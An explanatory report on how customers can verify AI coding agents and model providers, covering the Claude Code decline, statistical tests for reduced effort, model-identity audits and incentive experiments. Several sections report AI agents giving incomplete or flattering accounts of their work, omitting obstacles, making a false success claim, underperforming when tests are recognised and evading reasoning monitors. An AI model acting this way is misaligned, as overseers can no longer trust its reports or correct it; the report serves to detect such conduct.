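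Some users suspected that the real motive was to save computation. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) describes widespread speculation that the company was short of capacity, and includes a spokesperson's denial that Anthropic degrades models to cope with demand. Vanik's analysis compared estimated reasoning length at different times of day. After March 8, it was shortest at 5 pm and 7 pm Pacific time, which Vanik interpreted as a sign of rationing. Yet reasoning was longer during working hours than outside them, the opposite of what users had expected. Customers can detect a drop in effort from their logs, but they can't easily tell whether the provider wanted to shorten waits or cut its costs, because both would leave much the same traces.

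The three changes also don't explain most of the decline in Vanik's logs, as the weekly figures show.

| Week beginning | Reads per edit | Changes that week |
|---|---|---|
| January 26 | 21.8 | |
| February 2 | 6.3 | |
| February 9 | 5.2 | Adaptive thinking becomes the default |
| February 16 | 2.8 | |
| February 23 | 3.2 | |
| March 2 | 2.5 | Default effort lowered |
| March 9 | 2.2 | |
| March 16 | 1.7 | |
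| March 23 | 2.0 | Bug introduced |
| March 30 | 1.6 | |

The logs begin on January 30, so the first figure covers only three days. The ratio had dropped to 2.8 two weeks before Anthropic lowered the default, and the logs end two weeks before the instruction to write less. The reported symptoms align closely with Anthropic's three causes, as InfoQ noted, but the dates mostly don't. Adaptive thinking fits the dates better, though Anthropic did not list it among the causes. Part of the fall could also be due to the small early sample containing different work.

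Cherny's first answers show that a provider's reassurance may be of little value, even if it is sincere. According to vibecodehq, he confirmed that he knew of no internal change that could have caused the decline. He had replied to Laurenzo on April 6, when the bug had been live for eleven days.

### Why Anthropic's own checks missed the faults

Anthropic had better tools for finding the bug than any customer had. Its staff used Claude Code every day, but many ran versions built for testing new features instead of the public one. An internal experiment with message queues made the bug harder to reproduce. A separate change to how reasoning was displayed suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested public versions.

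The idle sessions that triggered the bug were ordinary for some heavy users, although Anthropic calls them a corner case. The programmer Simon Willison had 11 such sessions open when the explanation came out, and estimated that he spent more time prompting in them than in new ones. An automated test that starts a new session for every task would never have found the bug.

Human and automated code reviews missed the bug, which arose from how Claude Code's handling of past text, Anthropic's API and the model's extended reasoning worked together. During the investigation, Anthropic reran its AI code reviewer on the faulty change. With access to all the relevant code repositories, the reviewer found the bug when it used Opus 4.7, but not when it used the older Opus 4.6.

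An AI reviewer is attractive for the invoicing firm because it can read every patch and look for faults that no fixed rule describes. Anthropic's result suggests that the information a reviewer is given matters as well as its capability. But this was a rerun on a change already known to be faulty, and Anthropic did not publish how often the same reviewer flags sound changes, which matters because a reviewer that flagged every change would also have found the bug. The firm would be wise to choose a reviewer from a different provider, because a fault like this one could weaken an agent and its reviewer at the same time.

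The instruction to write less passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic ran a broader set of tests only during the investigation, removing lines from the agent's instructions to see what each one did. One of these tests showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the instruction.

On April 23, Anthropic reset the usage limits of all subscribers, whether or not the faults had affected them, but announced no refunds. It promised to have more staff use the public version, to run broad tests on every change to the agent's instructions, and to gradually roll out any change that might reduce quality.

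### How many test runs a small decline takes

A customer can also monitor an agent by giving it the same set of test tasks every week and recording how many it completes. This measures results directly, so an agent can't improve its score just by opening more files. However, small declines are hard to tell from luck.

Suppose an agent completes 70% of the tasks, and the firm wants to know whether a new version completes only 67%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of noticing the decline if it is real (the test's power). If p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, the number of runs needed on each version is about

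n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 comes from the limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the required power. Detecting a fall from 70% to 67% requires an n of about 3,750, but a fall to 60% requires only about 350, because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

A firm that ran 20 tests a night would need more than six months to collect 3,750 runs, and two and a half weeks to collect 350, but Anthropic's instruction to write less was in effect for four days. Anthropic did not say how many runs its 3% figure was based on, or whether it meant three percentage points or 3% of the original score. If it meant 3% of the original score, a 70% success rate would have fallen to 67.9%, and detecting that would take about 7,600 runs per version.

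Running the same tasks on both versions reduces these numbers. With different tasks, one version may do worse simply because it got harder ones. With the same tasks, the firm can ignore every task that both versions pass or both fail, and look only at those where the results differ. Suppose the old version alone passes 6.5% of the tasks and the new version alone passes 3.5%. The success rate has again fallen by three points, but the results differ on only 10% of tasks, and the firm needs

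n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.10 / 0.03² ≈ 870.

If the two versions' results were unrelated, they would differ on about 43% of tasks, and the formula would give about 3,750 again. Matching the tasks therefore helps less when the agent is inconsistent, such as when it passes a task on Monday and fails it on Tuesday for no particular reason. The firm usually can't rerun last month's version of a rented agent, but it can keep last month's results and compare them with new ones task by task.

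Easier tasks also need fewer runs. Detecting a fall in the success rate from 98% to 95% takes fewer than 600 runs per version, even without matching. But when someone cuts computation, performance on easy tasks may be the last to decline. In the simulation by Xu, Liu and colleagues, limiting computation hardly changed the overall success rate but sharply reduced success on the hardest bugs.

The firm can also expect two or three false alarms a year from chance alone if it makes a fresh comparison every week at the 5% level.

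Measures from the work record can reveal a change much faster. In Vanik's logs, the share of edits to files the agent had not read rose from 6.2% to 24.2% in the weeks after February 12. If edits were independent, about 60 from each period would be enough to detect a change that large. Edits within one session tend to resemble each other, so the true number is higher, but an active team could still collect enough in days. The firm can therefore combine the two methods, paying for a large set of test runs when the agent's reading habits change suddenly and using those runs to check whether the change did any harm.

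Even this may cost too much for a small customer. At $1 of computation each, 870 runs cost $870, about the price of 109 patches at $8 each. The provider can spread that cost over all its customers and sees far more work records than any one of them. Vanik's analysis suggests that Anthropic monitor whether rules like those in the analysis are triggered more often across all users. This would catch widespread faults early, but it would leave the monitoring to the company whose effort is in question, and it can't replace tests of which model the provider is running.

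### What agents leave out of their reports

Most customers rely on the agent's own account of what it did. *Prompt discipline is engineering infrastructure* (Rajiv, 2026) describes three sub-agents that each worked on part of the same software release. All three delivered substantial code, but not everything Rajiv had asked for, and their reports made the gaps sound like reasonable engineering decisions. If Rajiv had accepted the reports, the release would have shipped broken.

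Newer models sometimes report problems less fully than older ones. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two new models scored about the same as their predecessor on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they failed more often than their predecessor to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

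An agent's diligence and its honesty about its work can also move in opposite directions. In September 2026, OpenAI withheld another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model had improved on "model laziness", the tendency to put in less effort when a task becomes hard.

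For the invoicing firm, an omission could be worse than a failed patch. Suppose the agent can't open the file with the year-end tax rates, guesses the rates and doesn't say so in its report. The engineer has no reason to check them, and the tests may not cover them. But the work record shows the failed attempt to open the file. A program can list every failed step missing from the report, and an engineer can read that list in a minute.

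The firm can also check what the report does say. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, propose that agents attach a few structured claims to each proposal, and that the recipient verify a random sample of them. If V is the gain from getting a bad proposal accepted, L the loss if a check exposes a false claim, and p the chance of exposure, lying does not pay when

p(V + L) ≥ V,

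leaving aside any difference in the cost of writing the two reports. Suppose the reseller earns its $8 fee if the firm accepts an untested patch with a false report, forfeits a $30 bond if the firm exposes the report, and earns nothing if it admits that it skipped the tests. Then p must be at least 8/38, or 21%. If the report makes four claims and one is false, checking one claim at random on every job gives a 25% chance of exposure, which is enough.

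Bańka and Chudziak tested the idea with two agents built on GPT-4.1, a trader that proposed financial positions and a risk manager that approved or rejected them. When the trader gave no structured claims, approvals of sound but borderline proposals fell sharply. With the claims, approvals recovered, and few bad proposals got through at any rate of checking the researchers tried. The researchers had instructed the risk manager to reject borderline proposals that came without claims, which largely explains the first result. The checks themselves may not have deterred much, since few bad proposals got through even with little checking.

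The rejection rule may be the more useful part for delegated work, because checking claims can't expose what the agent never mentioned. The firm could require every report to state which tests the agent ran, which files it failed to open and which parts of the task it left unfinished, and reject any report that leaves one of these blank. An agent that guessed the tax rates would then have to disclose the missing file or make a statement that the log contradicts.

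These checks work best on an agent's actions, which leave a trace outside the model, and its visible reasoning is weaker evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning. In tests for deliberate underperformance, detection has so far been unreliable, especially when a model hides what it is doing or recognises that it is being tested. A clean result is therefore weak evidence of full effort. The evaluator Apollo Research, quoted by Transformer, reached a similar conclusion about low rates of misbehavior in its tests of GPT-6 Astra.

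All these methods depend on who keeps the agent's logs. Vanik could analyze the logs because Claude Code stores them on the user's computer. By default, though, Claude Code deletes them after a few weeks, and most of Vanik's logs from January were gone. If a reseller runs the agent on its own servers, the firm may receive only the patch and a summary. The contract then has to require the reseller to send the firm a copy of each log as the work happens, before either side knows whether the patch is any good.

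## Testing whether the provider runs the model it sold

Even a complete log of the coding agent's actions doesn't show which model chose them. A provider could sell one model and run a cheaper one, and the log would still list sensible file reads and test runs. The invoicing firm could wait to see whether its patches get worse, but by the earlier formula, it would need about 1,360 attempted bug fixes from each model to reliably detect the five-point gap that Saig and colleagues found between GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini.

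Identifying the model directly can take far less work. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) identified models by their one-word answers to requests such as "Name a smell". Models mostly give the same popular answer, but each also has unusual answers it tends to repeat, such as "petrichor" where most answer "lavender". Forty one-word answers identified the right model out of 94 in 92.5% of cases.

The main advantage of checking the inputs to the work instead of its quality is that the firm doesn't need an engineer who can judge tax code and doesn't have to wait a year for faults to appear. One test gives evidence about every job the model is doing at the time, and one tester can publish the result for all customers. The result is also harder for the provider to dispute. A provider can blame a bad patch on a hard bug, but that excuse doesn't explain why a model sold as Llama answers like Gemma.

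### How a provider gains

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills*, write the provider's extra profit as the amount it bills minus the real cost of the work. For tokens alone, this is

P = Bc − Nc′,

where B is the number of tokens on the bill, N the number the provider really generated, c the cost per token of the advertised model and c′ that of the model it ran. The formula leaves out normal profit, so P is zero for an honest provider.

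Suppose the advertised model costs $10 per million tokens. The provider generates 15,000 tokens with a model that costs $2 per million and bills for 20,000 tokens of the advertised one. It collects 20 cents and spends 3. Of the 17-cent difference, 12 cents come from using the cheaper model and 5 from the 5,000 tokens it billed for but never generated. Tool use adds similar terms to the formula, because a provider might bill for ten searches and run six, or send them to a cheaper search service.

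Customers usually can't count the tokens they are billed for, because providers hide a model's full reasoning, partly to stop competitors from copying it. Sun and colleagues found that four OpenAI reasoning models generated between 25 and 46 hidden tokens for every token of the answer, so about 96% or more of the billed output was hidden. They also trained small neural networks to predict how long the model DeepSeek-R1 had reasoned. The predictions came within 25% of the true length in only 20–29% of cases, so a customer would have little basis for disputing a bill that was a quarter too high. The paper is about incentives and doesn't show that any provider has padded a bill.

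*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence of cheaper models. It describes an unofficial reseller that charged 9% more than OpenAI for GPT-4o mini, but whose answers resembled those of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. The real GPT-4o mini scored 44.6% on graduate-level science questions and Qwen scored 42.9%, while on competition mathematics GPT-4o mini scored 14.4% and Qwen 3.3%. A customer who asked mostly ordinary questions would have had little reason to suspect a cheaper model.

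Contracts that pay by result can make such a switch unprofitable, but most customers pay per token or by subscription.

### What an outsider can check

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compares the main methods for auditing a service by sending it prompts and reading the replies. The auditor usually has a trusted copy of the advertised model, and tests whether the service's replies come from the same distribution as the copy's. Some services also return log probabilities, which show how much probability the model assigned to each token.

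The hardest case was a quantized model, a version compressed by storing its numbers less precisely, for example in 8 bits instead of 16.

| Method | Where it loses power |
|---|---|
| Train a classifier on each model's writing style | About 98% accurate between different models in earlier work, but about 50%, no better than guessing, between a model and its compressed version |
| Ask the model what it is | Models usually know their family but not their size or compression, and a hidden instruction can change the answer |
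| Compare benchmark scores | An 8-bit Llama 3 70B scored 77.8% on a general knowledge test, against 78.2% for the original |
| Turn off randomness and look for identical answers | Real services never matched the local copy exactly on 100 prompts |
| Compare the two sets of answers statistically | Almost no power when only a fifth of the answers come from the compressed model |
| Compare log probabilities | The strongest signal, but many services don't disclose them, and they vary with hardware and software |

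The statistical comparison, called model equality testing, counts the positions at which two answers contain the same token. Suppose two answers from the trusted copy match in 12 positions on average, and so do two answers from the provider. If an answer from the trusted copy and one from the provider also match in 12 on average, the test statistic is 12 + 12 − 2 × 12 = 0. If they match in only 10, it is 4. To judge whether 4 is large, the auditor repeatedly shuffles the answers between the two sets and counts how often the shuffled sets give a statistic of at least 4.

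A compressed model with the same scores may do the customer no harm, and it is reassuring that the tests are weakest where the difference is smallest. But similar scores on one test can hide a large gap on harder work, as the example of Qwen and GPT-4o mini shows. All these methods also assume that the provider treats test questions like any other request, which may not be true.

### Ranking an answer among trusted ones

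Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, tried to get more information from each answer. The auditor runs a trusted copy with the same settings as the provider and proceeds as follows:

1. Send 100 ordinary prompts to the provider, once each.
2. Have the trusted copy answer each prompt 100 times.
3. Score every answer by how unexpected its words are to the trusted copy. A token that was the copy's first choice has rank 1, its second choice rank 2, and so on. The score is the average logarithm of these ranks, so an answer made up entirely of first choices scores 0.
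4. For each prompt, find where the provider's score falls among the trusted scores, using r = (L + uE)/100. L is the number of trusted answers with a lower score, E the number with the same score, and u a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties.
5. Test whether the 100 values of r are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the provider runs the advertised model, its answer is another sample from that model, so r is equally likely to fall anywhere in the range. A different model's answers tend to cluster in parts of the range.

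Take a small example with five prompts. The provider's first answer scores higher than 60 trusted answers and ties with 4. If u is 0.5, then r = (60 + 2)/100 = 0.62. The auditor sorts the five values and compares them with an even spread of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, using the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ(eᵢ − rᵢ)²,

where n is the number of prompts, eᵢ the evenly spread value and rᵢ the provider's value in the same position.

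| What the provider runs | Values of r, in order | ω² |
|---|---|---|
| The advertised model | 0.12, 0.34, 0.45, 0.71, 0.88 | 0.02 |
| A cheaper model | 0.62, 0.75, 0.83, 0.91, 0.97 | 0.65 |
| A cheaper model for one answer in five | 0.12, 0.34, 0.45, 0.71, 0.97 | 0.03 |

With five prompts, an honest provider would exceed about 0.44 only one time in twenty. The auditor would therefore reject the provider in the second row but not the one in the third, whose single odd answer among honest ones is not enough to exceed that threshold.

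Zhu and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google. They replaced a growing share of its answers, from none to all, with answers from a 4-bit version. Averaged over all shares, the rank test's power was 0.39, compared with 0.21 for model equality testing. Power should rise with the share, so the rank test's power can be at most about 0.49 when a fifth of the answers come from the 4-bit version. On programming prompts, which matter more to the invoicing firm, the rank test's average power was 0.14, slightly below the 0.17 for model equality testing.

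The test's average power against an 8-bit version of Gemma was 0.05, the same as its false alarm rate. In the deterrence condition, d therefore equals f, so no penalty based on this test would discourage a provider from using 8-bit compression.

### Honest services that fail

A provider can fail a test even when it runs the right model. When Zhu and colleagues applied model equality testing to a Mistral model on Hugging Face's service, the test found a difference every time. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each answer. After the researchers restored it, the test found a difference only 21% of the time.

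These tests can also fail because providers often add a hidden instruction to each request, which changes the answers without changing the model. According to Parikh, *AgentProv* (2026) found that with such an instruction in place, model equality testing wrongly rejected the correct model 67% of the time, and the rank test did so 53% of the time. The paper's own method identifies a model by which tools it calls, which suits coding agents, and it rejected all 630 mismatched pairs of models in the paper's evaluation.

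An auditor can also raise the threshold until providers with honest settings pass, but this reduces the test's power. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) allowed for differences in temperature (how randomly a model picks its words), penalties for repetition, default instructions and compression. With this allowance and 200 requests, neither model equality testing nor the rank test could detect a provider that replaced 10% of its answers. Much of the power of both tests therefore depends on knowing the provider's settings.

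Their own test first scores each answer by how unlikely it is under the advertised model. It then finds the one temperature at which the batch looks normal, which removes most of the effect of settings an honest provider might use. Finally, it counts the answers whose scores are still more than three standard deviations above normal. It raises an alarm if the count in 200 answers exceeds a threshold of 5 to 8, depending on the model and the length of the answers. On 26 honest services, the false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. For short answers, the power was as follows:

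| Advertised model | Cheaper model | 5% of answers replaced | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 4 26B | 0.29 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.73 |

The test costs less than 16 cents in fees and takes a few minutes on a graphics processor. But in longer answers, it rarely detected the previous Qwen release when the developer's own platform served it. Its power there was at most 0.07, even at 25%. Services running 4-bit versions also passed when answers were short.

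### Disclosed probabilities and attested hardware

Tests against a trusted copy work only for open-weight models, because nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic can run one of GPT-6.2 or Claude. A customer can compare a reseller's answers with those of the official service, but that doesn't help if the customer doubts the official service.

Customers can use log probabilities for a partial check by comparing a service's current outputs with its earlier ones. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" and requested one token in reply, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These vary a little even when nothing has changed, so the test compares averages over ten requests. In their experiments, it could detect a single step of further training. Checking a service every hour would cost 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's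 prices, compared with $146 for model equality testing.

The method shows that something changed, but not what changed or whether the service ran the right model to begin with. The researchers monitored 189 live services for over four months and found likely changes, including nine at the provider Fireworks (2.2 a year for each service). Some of these could be routine software updates.

The provider only has to disclose a few numbers with each token, but only 23% of the services that Chauvin and colleagues could reach on the marketplace OpenRouter did so. Providers have a reason to withhold them, since researchers have used such numbers to work out a model's internal dimensions.

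In hardware attestation, the provider runs the model in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of the processor that the provider cannot alter unnoticed. The hardware signs a report identifying the software it loaded, and that software checks a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the model's parameters. The customer verifies the signature and compares the hash with the expected one. This requires recent processors, an inference program that anyone can inspect, and the customer's trust in the chip's manufacturer. The model can stay secret, but then the hash only proves that the provider runs the same model each time.

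Cai and colleagues measured how much attestation slowed Llama 3 8B on one Nvidia H100 processor. With 64 simultaneous requests, throughput fell by about 3% and the first token took 16% longer to arrive. With one request at a time, throughput fell by 15%. For a busy provider, the slowdown is probably a smaller obstacle than setting up attestation and opening its software to inspection. Attestation could in principle cover effort too, if the inspected program included the limit on reasoning.

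### What audits of live services found

The worst results come from shadow APIs, unofficial resellers that often serve countries where the official service isn't available. Between September and December 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested 24 endpoints (an endpoint is one model as offered by one seller) from three such resellers. Eleven (45.8%) matched a different model from the one advertised, and another three deviated markedly from the official service. One reseller's DeepSeek-Reasoner behaved like a version that does not reason, and scored 39 percentage points lower in competition mathematics. On endpoints whose model the researchers knew, their method had a false alarm rate of 3% and a catch rate of 95%. Four of the eleven mismatches pointed to a larger or newer model than the one advertised, which is hard to explain as cost-cutting. Careless routing may explain some of the mismatches.

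*Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten gateways, which are services that offer many companies' models through one account. When GPT-5 answers came directly from OpenAI, the study's classifier recognised 97% of them as GPT-5. Among the nine gateways that sold the model, the share ranged from 13% to 97%, and at four it was below 75%.

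They also checked bills for GPT-4o. Two gateways charged more than their published prices for the tokens they reported, one by 7.6% and the other by 62.8%. A third charged the right amount for the tokens it reported, but it reported 82% more output tokens than OpenAI did for the same questions. It may have returned longer answers or counted tokens that never existed.

The results were much better on OpenRouter, which discloses the provider handling each request. In October 2026, Parikh spent $7.20 testing 96 endpoints for 13 open-weight models and found that 92 matched the advertised model. One of the other four was clearly selling Gemma 4 as Llama 4 Maverick. The model said it was Gemma 4 when asked, and the bills showed Gemma 4's token counts. Two cases remain unresolved, including one on the developer's own service. The last appeared to be the right model with its reasoning turned off.

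Parikh cites an earlier audit of Llama endpoints, which found that 11 of 31 deviated from the original model. The gap between the two audits comes largely from what each counted. The earlier one used model equality testing, which flags any difference in the answers, while Parikh looked for the closest match among known models. When Parikh also compared each endpoint with other sellers of the same model, 22 of the 96 differed, but 18 of those still matched the model they claimed to be. A customer who reads that a fifth of services "deviate" needs to know which kind of test produced the figure.

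### The right model with little effort

A provider can pass every identity test and still save on computation without substituting another model. Zhang and colleagues identified the Gemini 2.5 Flash sold by all three shadow resellers as genuine, but it scored about 37% on medical exam questions, compared with 83.8% through the official service. The researchers suspect that the resellers had switched off or sharply reduced the model's reasoning, though they could not confirm it. The Claude Code complaints also arose without a change to the underlying model.

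Endpoints for the same open-weight model can also differ in how often the model reasons before answering. Parikh found 15 endpoints for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Eleven reasoned on at least 99% of requests, three never did, and one did on 38%. These may be honest differences in default settings, but a customer who chose a seller by model name and price could get an agent that never reasons. The invoicing firm can check the number of reasoning tokens listed on its bill. A zero suggests that the model isn't reasoning, but a large number is reliable only if the provider reports it accurately.

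## Do penalties change how an AI agent works?

A firm that catches its reseller running the wrong model, or the right model with reasoning turned off, can withhold the fee or claim the reseller's bond. Supporters and critics of penalties disagree about whether this improves the next patch the agent writes, since the model has no money to lose. A penalty can prevent low effort only if it affects whoever decides how much effort the model uses.

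A penalty or reward could change how an AI agent works in three ways. Someone could tell the model about it in the instructions. Someone could change what the agent may use or do, for example by giving it more reasoning tokens, a better model or a second attempt. Or the firm that runs the agent could bear the penalty and change the agent's settings in response. Most experiments so far have tested only the first way, while the argument for bonds depends mainly on the third.

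There is a theoretical reason to doubt that words alone will work. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, proves that an agent maximising its payoff acts the same way in any two situations with the same options and payoffs. Promising a bonus that nobody pays changes neither, so it should not change what such an agent does. The promise can still change a model's output, because models are sensitive to wording, but only an experiment can show whether it does. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) also points out that developers cannot fully specify the rewards they train a model on, so nobody can be sure what the resulting agent optimises. The agent may therefore give no weight to promised money.

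### Promising a model money

Economists measure effort in people with dull tasks that anyone can do by concentrating, such as adding numbers or counting the zeros in a table. Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, gave eight of these tasks to 23 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, 20 times each. One version of the instructions said there was no payment, and another promised a bonus of $0.50 for each correct answer. Two more versions repeated these payment terms but also told the model it was a human participant.

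The models got 68.1% of answers right without the bonus and 68.6% with it. When the instructions described them as human, they got 68.6% right with or without the bonus. The detailed results don't suggest that some models improved while others got worse. For a given model and task, the bonus usually changed accuracy by no more than ten percentage points, or two answers out of 20, and a model that did better with the bonus on one task often did worse on another. Each version received 3,680 answers, so an overall gain of two or three points would probably have shown up.

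However, the experiment left little room for effort to vary. On four of the eight tasks, average accuracy was already 90% or higher. The researchers set reasoning to "high" for models that allowed it to be adjusted. They also limited every response to 2,048 tokens, including reasoning, and counted anything longer as wrong, so a model that reasoned longer because of the bonus could have scored worse as a result.

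Belotti and colleagues' results suggest that promising language models money doesn't make them more accurate on short puzzles when their reasoning is already set high. The paper concludes more broadly that models have no effort to adjust, because each query triggers a fixed computational process and the model always works at its maximum. This goes too far, because the number of reasoning tokens can vary from one turn to the next, as it did in Claude Code under adaptive thinking, and a coding agent can also stop before running the tests.

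### Preferred outcomes and plain instructions

Money may be the wrong thing to offer. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first measured what each of seven models preferred. The models chose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving a number of people from one country or another, protecting different animals, or adopting different policies. The researchers used these choices to fit a ranking for each model, and the rankings correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices held back from the fitting.

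They then gave the models four kinds of writing task: essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. The instructions presented each task as a competition and said that a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's entry won. That outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Three AI judges compared the entries from the two versions without seeing what the sponsor had offered. They judged each pair in both orders, because judges may favour whichever entry comes first.

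The researchers used a similar procedure to test three other changes to the instructions.

| Entry written with | Compared with | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred outcome as the prize | A dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| An appeal to try hard | No such appeal | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer or translator | "You are a skilled" one | 61.2% |
| A harmful cause as the prize | No prize | 40.5% |

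The first figure is consistent with chance, since its margin of error, 48.7% to 53.6%, includes 50%. Preferred outcomes did not reliably improve the work in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, while a direct appeal improved it in 25.

In the second row, the appeal to try hard won more than three quarters of its comparisons, on the same tasks and with the same judging procedure. So a result near 50% doesn't mean that the judges couldn't tell good work from bad or that the tasks left no room for improvement. Either problem would have kept the appeal near 50% too. The last row shows that the sentence about the prize could affect the models' output, because entries got worse when the prize would have funded something harmful, even after the researchers had removed outright refusals.

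Zhou and Ackerman also checked whether the preferences were too weak to matter. Larger gaps between the two outcomes made no difference, and neither did letting the models reason before writing essays. The appeal had easily beaten ordinary instructions, so the models were able to do better, but preferred prizes failed to beat those same instructions (48.6%).

The 76.8% figure probably overstates how much more care the models took. The appeal made the incident reports about 66 words longer on average, and the judges tended to prefer longer entries. In translation, where the clearest gains were in fluency and structure, the appeal won only 61.8% of comparisons. Even this smaller effect contradicts the idea that a model always works at its maximum.

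This suggests that it is worth the few extra words for the invoicing firm to ask the agent to read every file that calls the rounding function. There is no comparable evidence that telling it the reseller will lose a bond helps. The researchers did not test the most expensive frontier models, and their prizes benefited third parties, so a reward or penalty aimed at the model itself might work differently.

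### Giving the agent more to work with

Su compared wording with resources in one experiment. The experiment used 60 personal-assistant tasks, such as finding a meeting time that suits everyone, and a program checked the answers. Half of the 240 runs used neutral instructions, and the other half used instructions that said the agent's bonus and continued employment depended on success.

In each half, some runs had fixed resources: a small DeepSeek model with 1,200 tokens for reasoning and one attempt. The other runs sent the more valuable tasks to Kimi K3.1 Pro, a larger model, with 3,000 tokens for reasoning. These runs also had an outside check after every task, and the agent could retry a failed task once.

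| Instructions | Resources | Tasks done correctly | Scheduling tasks done correctly | Cost per task, in relative units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Fixed | 90.0% | 60% | 0.82 |
| Bonus and employment | Fixed | 86.7% | 53% | 0.88 |
| Neutral | Increased | 100% | 100% | 3.96 |
| Bonus and employment | Increased | 100% | 100% | 3.71 |

The bonus wording had no detectable effect (p = 0.62). This is weak evidence on its own, because nearly all the failures were among the 15 scheduling tasks, and the results for the two wordings differed by only two tasks out of 60. The experiment could easily have missed a modest effect in either direction. The only false claim of success came from a run with the bonus wording, but one case is too few to show that threats encourage lying.

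The extra resources raised the success rate on the scheduling tasks from 0.60 to 1.00, but multiplied the average cost across all tasks by 4.8. Most of that increase comes from the assumption that a token from the larger model costs four times as much, because the number of tokens rose by only a third. Each avoided failure cost about 31 units on average, compared with 0.9 for a success with fixed resources. Better targeting would have reduced the cost, because two of the three groups of tasks sent to the larger model had no failures to fix.

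The experiment shows that someone who controls the resources can buy better work on hard tasks. It doesn't show that the agent responded to an incentive, because a larger model did the work, with more room to reason and a second chance, and nothing depended on how well the agent had done earlier jobs. By Su's calculation, the stronger setup lowers the cost per success only if the cheap setup succeeds less than 21% of the time (1/4.8). Above that rate, a customer would pay for it only to avoid expensive failures.

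Su also ran a simulation, in which a full system of bonuses, reviews and promotions raised verified success from 54% to 81%. Su programmed the simulated agents to choose their effort according to what they would gain, so this result can't show whether real models respond to pay. Even in the simulation, raising the bonus by half changed the value obtained per unit of cost by less than 2%, while removing the component that matched resources to tasks cut it by 79%.

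### Experiments in which models respond

Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) found in *Motivation in Large Language Models* that a prompt's wording can change how much effort a model appears to make. They put short messages before more than 1,300 tasks and gave the tasks to five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. One message promised $1,000 for success. Another said the task was probably too difficult and there was no point in trying hard. An AI judge scored each answer for effort and other qualities.

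Encouraging messages had mixed effects. Discouraging ones reliably lowered the scores for effort and overall performance, and made the answers shorter. The main exception was a threat to take money away, which raised effort and performance more than a promised reward did in every model except Llama.

Telling a model that there is no point in trying hard is close to instructing it not to, so the results for the discouraging messages are consistent with Zhou and Ackerman's findings on direct appeals. The effect of the threatened loss is harder to explain that way, and that threat is the closest these experiments come to telling a model about a bond. But the threat also made answers longer, and a judge may mistake length for effort. The models are also old, and Su's threat to end the agent's employment had no noticeable effect on a much newer one, although that test was small.

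The clearest evidence of a response comes from Malenfant's game about checks that benefit someone else. In its most controlled version, the model can answer an easy question of its own and earn 0.35 points. Or it can give up those points and pay a cost k to find out which of its partner's options is unsafe. If it pays, the team succeeds, and the model receives a share α of a prize worth one point. The check is therefore in the model's own interest when

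α > 0.35 + k.

At a cost of 0.10, for example, the model needs a share of more than 0.45. The team as a whole gains from the check at every cost Malenfant tried, so a model that acts only on its own payoff will sometimes skip a worthwhile check.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol followed this rule almost exactly. It never paid for the check when that would leave it 0.05 points worse off, and always did when that would leave it 0.05 points better off. Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra paid in 0 of 405 decisions just below the threshold and 404 of 405 just above it.

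Two Anthropic models behaved differently. When the check was against their own interest, Claude Opus 4.8 still paid for it 46% of the time and Fable 5 did so 98% of the time. Both had correctly identified which choice would earn them more. In their visible reasoning, they sometimes acknowledged the loss and prioritized keeping the partner from making an unsafe choice. A penalty for skipping the check would have changed little for Fable 5, which almost always made the check anyway.

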